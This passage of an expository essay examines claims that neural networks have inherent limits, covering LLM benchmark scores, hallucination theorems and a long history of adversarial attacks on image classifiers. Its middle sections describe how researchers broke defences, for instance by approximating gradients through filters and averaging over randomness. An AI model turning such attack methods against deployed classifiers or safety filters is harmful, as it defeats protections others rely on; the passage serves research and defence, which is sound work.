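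The models collapsed on the puzzles, but a constant error rate per move does not explain the results. With eight disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made an error about once every 40 moves. At that rate it would have had a 46% chance of completing the 31 moves that five disks need, yet it solved five disks almost every time. It made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, so its error rate depended on the puzzle as well as on the number of steps.

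Since then, systems have completed much longer pieces of exact work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. The checker raises c a great deal because it rejects faulty steps and the model can then try again. The checker is outside the network, so this success doesn't show how often the network would catch its own errors unaided.

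### Questions chosen because models failed them

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a test of 2,500 questions, written by nearly 1,000 experts in more than a hundred subjects. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the full test, with 8.0%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

The low scores in early 2025 came largely from the way the organisers chose the questions. Before an expert reviewed a question, the organisers tested it on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. A multiple-choice question passed only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed, and reviewers chose the final set from these.

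A test made only of questions that existing models got wrong will produce a universal failure as long as models fail at something, so the failure is weak evidence of what language models can never learn. Similarly, if a class gets 80 questions out of 100 right and the teacher makes the next exam out of the other 20, the whole class will do badly, however able the students are. *Humanity's Last Exam* acknowledges that its low scores are "partially by design" and predicts that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025.

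The questions were nevertheless hard for the models of the time. If those models had failed at first only through bad luck, they would have got many of the questions right on a second try, but they didn't. The answer key may also have been wrong for some questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse. According to the analysis's title, about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

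The rise from 8% to 74.2% reflects both better models and access to tools, so it can't show how much of the recovery took place inside the network. The history of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, is more informative. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of short research projects written by professors and postdocs. Epoch AI suggested that some might remain unsolved by AI "for decades", according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), published by QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, fourteen months after the tier's launch.

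| Date | System | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

These scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems partway through. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. The corrected version, which *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates to 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If a third of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect mathematician will score about 67%. Anyone who had seen models level off near that score could easily have mistaken the effect of the faulty key for a limit of the models.

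Leaked answers could also explain the rise, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI and 25% of the others. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant.

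Tools do not explain most of the rise either. In one test described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro could already search the web and run code, but it scored only 13%. Something else must have improved a great deal by September 2026. Several things changed, according to He, who wrote problems for Tier 4. Developers train models with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a proof is valid, and let them think for longer. They also run several models together so that one checks another's work.

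The first two changes keep the same architecture. Running models together adds something outside the network, but a later test suggests that this contributes less than the model itself. First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten research problems in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, for $36, and ProofCouncil, a system academics built around the same model, solved nine, for $1,888. Most of the recovery on Tier 4 therefore probably came from large language models themselves. It is harder to confirm that these models were all transformers, because the leading companies publish little about how they design them.

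There is already a new test that nearly every model fails. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026. Low scores were again likely from the start, because the list left out any problem that a person or an AI had already solved. The scores show what these systems can do for $300 a problem, but they are not evidence of an intrinsic limit.

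### Counting

In May 2026 Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, gave more than 100 versions of language models lists such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items there were. As the lists grew longer, every model eventually stopped counting reliably, usually far below the length of text its developer said it could handle. Past that point, models often answered with round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Reasoning versions wrote several times as much but often did little better, and some did worse.

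Dai and Fan also examined the internal activity of one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found a pattern that rose with the true count and broke down at about 27 items, where the answers also went wrong. They concluded that models count with a finite supply of internal states, much as people count on their fingers, and that the results indicate "a fundamental limitation". This is better evidence than the failures alone because it offers a mechanism, but it covers only a few models and describes what training produced rather than what the architecture allows.

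Each model tested failed at some length, but the results don't show that every possible model must. Newer models could often count further than older ones, as one would expect if developers can keep raising the limit. The study also came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show where the strongest current models fail.

A model could also count further by copying out the list with a number beside each item, much as it can track the rearranged cups by writing down their order after every move. The reasoning versions had room to do this and still gained little, so they had apparently not learned to, but nothing in a transformer's design rules it out. A model that can run code could count the list with a one-line program, though it would then fall outside the class that Dai and Fan set out to test.

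### Is hallucination inevitable?

Language models sometimes present false statements as fact, which is called hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) try to prove that no language model can avoid this. They define the ground truth as a function that gives the correct output for every input, and hallucination as any difference between the model's output and that function's output.

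For any model that a computer can run, there is a ground truth that the model gets wrong on every question. It consists of the model's own answers, each with an extra word at the end. A computer can compute this ground truth by running the model. The same idea works against a list of models, in what mathematicians call a diagonal argument. The ground truth differs from the first model on the first question, from the second model on the second question, and so on. So no model can be right about every function that a computer can compute.

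The proof assumes only that a computer can run the language model. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) says the result holds for any architecture and any training data, and infers that models need outside aids such as document retrieval. But a computer can also run a model combined with a fixed collection of documents, so the proof applies to that combination too. The theorem does establish an intrinsic weakness, but every design a computer can run shares it, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of these designs to another.

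The theorem also doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong about the questions people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts it but argues that, with enough good training data, the inputs that cause hallucinations can be so improbable that they hardly matter.

An earlier argument is closer to how models work. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate of hallucination for models that predict text well, even under ideal conditions. The result applies to calibrated models, which are roughly those whose probabilities for different texts match how often such texts appear in the data. Further training can make a model less calibrated, for example by teaching it to decline questions.

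The main reply to the claim that hallucination is inevitable is that a model can decline to answer. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the ground truth is something else, but in ordinary speech it isn't one. A program that answers a fixed list of checked questions and declines all others never states a falsehood. It is less useful than a chatbot, so it remains open how many questions a model can answer before it has to risk being wrong.

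*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models guess when they could decline. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is never less than the zero for declining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes that never declining is the best strategy under this scoring.

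If a wrong answer loses k points instead, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average. That is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k), so with a penalty of three points a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the existing, widely used tests to change their scoring to stop penalising uncertainty. This remedy leaves the architecture unchanged, which implies that at least part of the weakness is not inherent to the architecture.

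Better scoring works only if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The models that took *Humanity's Last Exam* in early 2025 often gave wrong answers with high confidence. The First Proof test of October 2026 penalised wrong answers to encourage systems to leave problems unanswered when unsure, but every solution from the one system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, contained major errors. However, neither hallucination theorem shows that a model cannot learn to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

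## The record of broken defences for image classifiers

Multiplication problems and puzzles stay the same while models improve, but attackers can study each new defence and look for an input that gets past it. The longest record of this kind of contest comes from image recognition.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading classifier recognises with 88% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the classifier is 99% confident that the picture shows guacamole.

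Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. In the usual test, the attacker may change each number by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit. Nobody can try every permitted change, so testers count an image as safe if their attacks fail on it. Published figures are therefore upper limits on robust accuracy, which better attacks may lower.

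### Why small changes add up

The simplest classifier adds up weighted inputs, like one unit of a perceptron. Suppose a positive total means "cat". An attacker who may change each input by ε should lower the inputs with positive weights and raise those with negative weights. Each change then lowers the total, which falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Suppose a classifier has 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1, each with a weight of size 0.05, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.03. Each change moves the total by 0.0016, but if all the changes push the same way, they move it by 4.8. With the usual conversion from totals to probabilities, that can take the classifier from 92% sure that the picture shows a cat to 92% sure that it doesn't. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.09, so a classifier can cope well with random noise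 and still be easy to fool.

The gradient used to attack an image classifier gives, for each pixel, how fast the network's error would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly. An attacker uses it to change the picture so that the error rises, leaving the network's weights alone. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights and lower the error, and Carlini says in his talk that if you can train your model, you can attack it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value.

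The linear example is only part of the explanation. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out that the example doesn't easily explain why multi-step attacks work better than single-step ones, and that researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist.

### Thirty broken defences

By 2017, attempts to make networks classify altered images correctly had gone badly, so some researchers tried to detect such images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them and evaded them all. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

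One defence trained a network to put altered pictures of handwritten digits in a separate class. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner had made for the undefended network. They then aimed the same attack at the defended network, and it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before. Researchers use the term adaptive attack for one designed against a specific defence. The designers of the detectors had studied the adversarial examples that known attacks produced, and wrongly assumed that future ones would have the same features.

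A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The nine included every accepted defence that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network, except two that came with proofs. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they hid the direction an attacker needs but left the adversarial examples in place.

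Some of the seven defences first cleaned up the image with a filter that has no useful gradient. The cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, so an attacker can run the filter normally but calculate the gradient as if the filter did nothing. Other defences added randomness, which makes the gradient different on every run, but an attacker can average over many runs. Others used so many repeated steps that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control, but an attacker can restate the problem to avoid those steps. Athalye and colleagues used these methods to break six defences completely and one partly, and four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy when tested on their own.

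In 2017 almost no designers of new defences tried adaptive attacks on them, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented all of them with well-known techniques. They reported every defence they had chosen, whatever the result, and the designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked. For most of the thirteen, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended network.

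The three studies covered 32 defences and broke 30 of them, at least in part. With 30 failures and two successes, Laplace's rule gives a 91% chance that the next defence will fail. But the 30 failures were far from independent. Carlini (2020) writes in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that the newer defences failed in basically the same way as the older ones. They often just made gradient descent difficult, although their designers argued at length otherwise.

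### How weak tests made defences look sound

A tester who fails to break a defence can't easily tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak, since both produce high robust accuracy. Carlini gives three reasons why weak attacks were common. Strong attacks are difficult to design, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security. Each of the main conferences received 50 to 100 defences at a time and had too few reviewers who could check them. And someone who has spent six months on a defence has little reason to break it, because a negative result is hard to publish.

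In his talk, Carlini demonstrates an extreme case, a defence published at a leading security conference. It had 92% accuracy on ordinary images, but when he ran the designers' own attack on a sample of them, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that raises accuracy is going in the wrong direction, so Carlini reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Defences have continued to fail in similar ways. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) cut one defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. They had to correct an earlier version of their results because a bug had made the changes to the images ten times too large, so people who break defences make mistakes too. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that add dummy classes to the real ones. Standard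 attacks stop once they push an image into a dummy class, which doesn't harm the defender, so tests that rely on these attacks severely overestimate the defences.

Some recent defences have held up better against attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports attacks on defences that compress and rebuild an image before the network classifies it. One kept 79% accuracy when the attackers used its true gradients, but only 1% when they used a smooth approximation. Two others, which rebuild more realistic images, lost little accuracy under adaptive attacks.

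### Defences that held

Adversarial training was one of the two defences that Athalye and colleagues did not break. Before each weight update, the trainer alters the training images to fool the current network, usually with ten steps of projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. This aims to minimise the average, over the training images, of the largest error that any permitted change can cause. Under Athalye and colleagues' attack, the network still got 47% of CIFAR-10 images right, while an ordinary network gets almost none. Adversarial training doesn't hide the gradient, so the usual attacks can follow it as intended, but they still fail on many images.

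Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because someone may find a better attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that 98 adversarially trained networks averaged 87.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, about 7.6 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Training against one kind of change to an image gives only limited protection against others.

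Certified defences come with a proof. The best-known method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A slight change to the image barely alters the range of noisy copies, so an answer that wins by a wide margin will still win. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how large a change it can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share p of the votes, no change shorter than this can alter the answer:

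guaranteed length = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the guaranteed length is 0.58. Changing all 3,072 inputs by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, so the guarantee doesn't cover every change the usual test allows. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to recognise.

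The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do. But the system estimates p from a sample of copies, so there is a small, known chance that the guarantee is wrong. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the guaranteed length is typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that the method needs a lot of computation.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

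RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows leading results on CIFAR-10, including one from the copy of the leaderboard in *Auto-ART* (2026). The 2018 figure comes from different attacks. For the last row, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (*MeanSparse*, 2024) added a method called MeanSparse to the network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained.

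| Year | Network | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Early adversarial training | 47% | Athalye and colleagues |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | RobustBench |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 65.87% | *Auto-ART* |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | 75.28% | Amini and colleagues |

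In July 2026 Bunzel still listed MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals, and no gradient passes through the suppressed part. Its score calls for some caution because hidden gradients misled earlier testers, although one of AutoAttack's four attacks doesn't use gradients. If the whole gain were false, the record would go back to 73.71%.

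Carlini says in his talk that results up to 2020 had made him fairly optimistic, because a straight line through them would have reached about 90% within a few years, but progress then levelled off. He says that more than nine thousand papers in ten years brought very limited progress on a task any five-year-old can do. He advises people who work on language model safety to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first.

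Carlini also allows that the field may have set itself too hard a problem, since it assumes an attacker who knows everything about the network and can alter any pixel. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) develop this objection in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They argue that reviewers expect a nearly perfect model, although in practice a model is a small part of a larger system. A real attacker usually has to send the system many odd-looking queries, which a defender can notice in time to block the attack. If they are right, the record exaggerates how insecure a well-run system has to be, but it is still good evidence about networks on their own.

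### Images that people misread too

Even people would probably not score 100% on this benchmark. Under attack, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people then tried to classify the altered versions of those images and got about 64% right on average. Even if they had made no mistakes on the other 7,371 images, their accuracy on the whole test would have been about 90%.

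Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. They accepted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like a different animal or object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to about 96%.

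The benchmark's rules assume that a change of 8 on a scale of 255 never alters what a picture shows, but for some of these tiny photographs it does. Part of the apparent weakness therefore comes from the test, as with the faulty answer key in FrontierMath. The size of that part is uncertain, because all three people tested belonged to the research team. The images were also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse on images designed to fool people. But the curves that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their training runs also level off near 90%.

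### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli suggest why the rest of the gap is so hard to close. An image made of 3,072 numbers is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. For each class, such as "cat", they studied the region where the network assigns that class more than 90% confidence. To explore the region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network confidently classified the image as a cat. Most of the resulting images still looked like noise to a person.

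They then measured how many dimensions the region fills. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the sampled images along different directions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the variance is λ along k directions and zero along the rest, the ratio is (kλ)²/(kλ²) = k. For an ordinary network with no robustness, it was about 3,060, nearly the maximum of 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. Salvatore and colleagues often compare 3,060 with about 20, but for CIFAR-10 the 20 comes from a second measure, based on distances between neighbouring images. On that measure the network's region had at least 500 dimensions, so the gap is very large on both measures.

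A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid. Each dimension the region lacks adds 1/6 to the average squared distance from the region to a random image. A region with 10 dimensions lacks 3,062, so the squared distance is about 510, almost the same as between two random images. For a region with all 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance is about 50. The usual test allows only about 3, so the model accounts better for why the distance falls than for how far it falls. In real networks, the measured distance fell close to zero as the number of dimensions rose.

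Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, and those regions were further from random images. But even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, some 25 times that of real photographs. In a few of their smallest regions, the sampled images began to look like dogs, deer and horses.

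This result is a correlation. Nobody varied the number of dimensions while holding everything else fixed, and the only causal argument is in the ellipsoid model. Nearly all robust networks on RobustBench were trained adversarially, which could shrink the regions and improve robustness independently. A better test would be to train networks to have smaller regions without using adversarial examples and check whether they were more robust.

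The same problem appears in CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. It also had regions that filled most of the space, even for a caption of random letters. But training has already reduced the ratio from about 3,060 to about 250 in networks of broadly similar design, so the size of the regions depends at least partly on training. In some other explanations, including several theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable, the cause is the number of dimensions in the images, which training cannot change.

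### Two predictions from the same record

By 2018, someone who knew this history could have predicted that the next defence to claim high robustness would fail once experts attacked it, and that prediction has mostly been right. They could also have predicted that no classifier would ever become much more robust, which was wrong. Under attack, the best network misclassified 53% of CIFAR-10 images in 2018 and about 25% in 2024, and some of the remaining images fool people too.

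A forecaster could correctly predict that the next defence would fail just by expecting designers to keep testing their own work badly, and there was plenty of evidence that they would. Ruling out progress would have required an argument about the architecture. The forecaster could not get one from the broken defences, because many of them had failed by hiding the gradient, which adversarial training does not do. A forecaster who grouped all defences together would have counted the failures of gradient-hiding methods as evidence against adversarial training.

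A recent defence will test both predictions again. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of oscillator-like units that pull their neighbours towards agreement, which may keep small disturbances from growing. The network reached 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without training on adversarial examples. An ordinary network with the same pretraining had almost no robustness, which suggests that the architecture matters. The 76.63% figure is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's, because it comes from a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks.

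The oscillators start in random states, and randomness was one of the things that misled testers in 2018. Habibi and colleagues allowed for this by averaging the gradient over 20 random runs, and they also tried attacks that use no gradients. Given how earlier defences fared, outside experts will probably still lower the reported robustness. If it stays well above zero, a change of architecture will have produced robustness that earlier networks got mostly from adversarial training.

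## Theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable

By 2018 attackers had broken so many defences that some theorists asked whether any defence could work. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018) that for some kinds of data no defence can work, whatever the classifier. Their proof uses concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces.

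### Most of a sphere is near its equator

On a globe of radius 1, a strip reaching 0.05 north of the equator covers about three degrees of latitude. The southern hemisphere and this strip together make up 52.5% of the surface.

With 3,072 dimensions, the same strip covers almost the whole northern hemisphere. The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√3072, or 0.018. The point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates. A height of 0.05 is nearly three times the typical size, and only about 0.3% of points on the sphere lie higher.

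Shafahi and colleagues use a general formula for this. In n dimensions, the share of the sphere that lies further than ε from a given half is at most

√(π/8) × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For n = 3,072, this bound is 1.3% at ε = 0.05, slightly looser than the true figure, and about one in seven million at ε = 0.1.

Of all regions that cover at least half the sphere, a hemisphere covers the least after we add every point within ε of it. So if a region of any shape covers half the sphere, at least 98.7% of the sphere lies inside it or within 0.05 of it.

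### From the sphere to adversarial examples

Suppose every image is a point on this sphere and a classifier labels every point. Suppose also that one label, say "cat", covers no more than half the sphere. The other labels then cover at least half, so at most 1.3% of the sphere is more than 0.05 away from every point they cover. A cat image outside that 1.3% is either already misclassified or within 0.05 of a point that has another label. If cat images are spread evenly over the sphere, at least 98.7% of them are misclassified or have an adversarial example.

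Cat images may be packed more densely in some places than in others. If their density is never more than V times that of an even spread, the safe part of the sphere contains at most V times 1.3% of them. The share of vulnerable cat images is then at least

1 − V√(π/8) × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

With V = 10, at least 86% are vulnerable. With V = 75, the formula gives a number below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

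The proof does not refer to how the classifier works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the result is about geometry, not any particular architecture. If real images met the proof's conditions, every possible classifier, including a person, would be inherently vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 fill a cube rather than a sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct a misprint in its formula. If the density is at most U times that of an even spread, the share of images that are vulnerable to changes of length ε is at least

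1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

For evenly spread images and a length of 1, that is over 99%. A length of 1 is small, since opposite corners of a cube with 3,072 dimensions are about 55 apart.

### What the theorem assumes

Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point with a different label as an adversarial example, even if the correct answer has changed too. Suppose the true classes are the two hemispheres of a high-dimensional sphere. A perfect classifier puts its boundary at the equator, and nearly every point is within 0.05 of it, so nearly every point has an adversarial example even though the classifier labels every point correctly. A stricter definition requires the classifier to be wrong about the altered image, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. Theorists have proved inevitability under this definition as well, but only for classifiers that already make some mistakes.

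Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the definitions nearly agree when the classifier is accurate and the changes are tiny, because such changes rarely alter what a photograph shows. That is also a reason to doubt that photographs meet the theorem's conditions. The correct labelling is itself a classifier, so if the conditions held, small changes would usually turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of something else.

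How one measures a change also matters. Under the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, or 0.031, per pixel value, the cube theorem guarantees very little. Suppose a classifier answers "light" if one particular pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. An attacker can change the answer only when that value is within 0.031 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of evenly spread images. The classifier is useless, but it shows that this kind of attack isn't inevitable even when the data are evenly spread.

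Real images are more likely to break the remaining condition, the limit on density, than any of the others. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate this with MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Replacing each pixel with a two-by-two block of identical pixels gives the picture four times as many dimensions. But the best possible classifier is no easier to fool, because the picture and the smallest change that fools the classifier both double in length. The enlarged digits are packed more densely into their larger space, which cancels the effect of the extra dimensions.

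Shafahi and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than digits enlarged this way, even after adversarial training, though both have about the same number of dimensions. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the images rather than the number of dimensions. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how changes to an image are measured.

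### How fast errors spread in real image sets

A classifier's mistakes form a region, and an attacker succeeds on every image within reach of that region. The best robustness possible at a given error rate therefore depends on how slowly a region of that size can grow as the attacker's reach increases. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for slow-growing regions in real image sets. They drew boxes around dense clusters of images, treated everything outside the boxes as the error region, and counted how many more images came within the attacker's reach. They compared the results with those of adversarially trained networks.

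| Images and permitted change per pixel value | Share in the error region | Share within the attacker's reach | Trained network's errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 52.96% |

On the digits, the network was close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration of measure could explain an error rate of about 29%, but the network's was 53%. The true limits may be lower, because a better search might find regions that grow more slowly. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) improved the estimates by using regions with a flat boundary. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure is not the only cause of the vulnerability. But they had found only a region, and they warned that training a classifier whose mistakes fill exactly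 that region might be infeasible.

### Data packed into small regions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the images in at least one class lie in a tiny part of the space, whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They call such data concentrated, which is confusing because concentration of measure is a property of evenly spread data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such data localised.

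Localised classes could still overlap, so Pal and colleagues also require the regions where the classes lie to be well separated. A robust classifier then exists, and it gives each class's label to every input near that class's region.

In one of their examples, again on the sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a point P and gets denser without limit towards P, while the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because the density has no upper limit, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee here. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies about 1.57 from P, a quarter of the way round the sphere. A boundary 0.8 from P therefore leaves nearly every point of both classes safe from changes of up to 0.7.

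Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localised real images are, using pictures of vegetable seeds and food as well as AI-generated pictures. For each class, they calculated the volume of a box just large enough to hold all its images. For seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average volume was about e^(−0.80n), where n is 3,072, so somewhere in the box the density must be at least e^2458 times that of an even spread across the whole cube. At that density, the cube theorem guarantees adversarial examples only for changes of length about 28 or more, whereas two images of random noise are typically only about 23 apart. These volumes are rough, partly because the researchers had to fill out the sets with flipped, cropped and filtered copies, but no plausible correction would make the guarantee meaningful.

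### Larger images are still easier to attack

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks, with and without defences, on the same pictures at four sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change to a pixel value enough to fool it on 90% of images. From the smallest size to the largest, this change fell about sixfold for food, 15-fold for seeds and more than 20-fold for the AI-generated pictures.

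The theorem's conditions fail badly, but the trend people had used it to explain is real. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks. Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in the networks, whose class regions extend in far too many dimensions.

Large images don't seem to force the extra vulnerability. A system could average neighbouring pixels to shrink a large image to 64 by 64, then pass it to the network for that size. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change as when attacking that network directly. The system would lose some accuracy, because networks for small images miss fine detail. But at least part of the extra vulnerability is not inevitable, and comes from what networks learn to rely on in larger images.

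### A robust classifier may exist but be hard to find

Pal and colleagues' proof does not, in general, provide a way to build the classifier. Building it requires knowing where each class lies, and a model has to learn that from examples during training.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or nobody may have found the right algorithm yet. They argue against a shortage of data by proving that, for a broad set of tasks, fairly few examples are enough if a robust classifier exists and computing time is unlimited. They also construct an artificial task for which a robust classifier exists and ordinary learning is easy, but no efficient method that relies on statistical averages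 of the data, such as gradient descent, can find one.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) builds a similar task out of cryptography. Each input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the first bit gives the class. The remaining bits are random in one class and come from a pseudorandom generator in the other, which is a program whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key. An ordinary classifier only has to read the first bit. Once an attacker sets that bit to 0 in every input, the classifier has to tell random strings from pseudorandom ones. Someone with the key can do this, so a robust classifier exists, but no practical amount of training on examples will find it.

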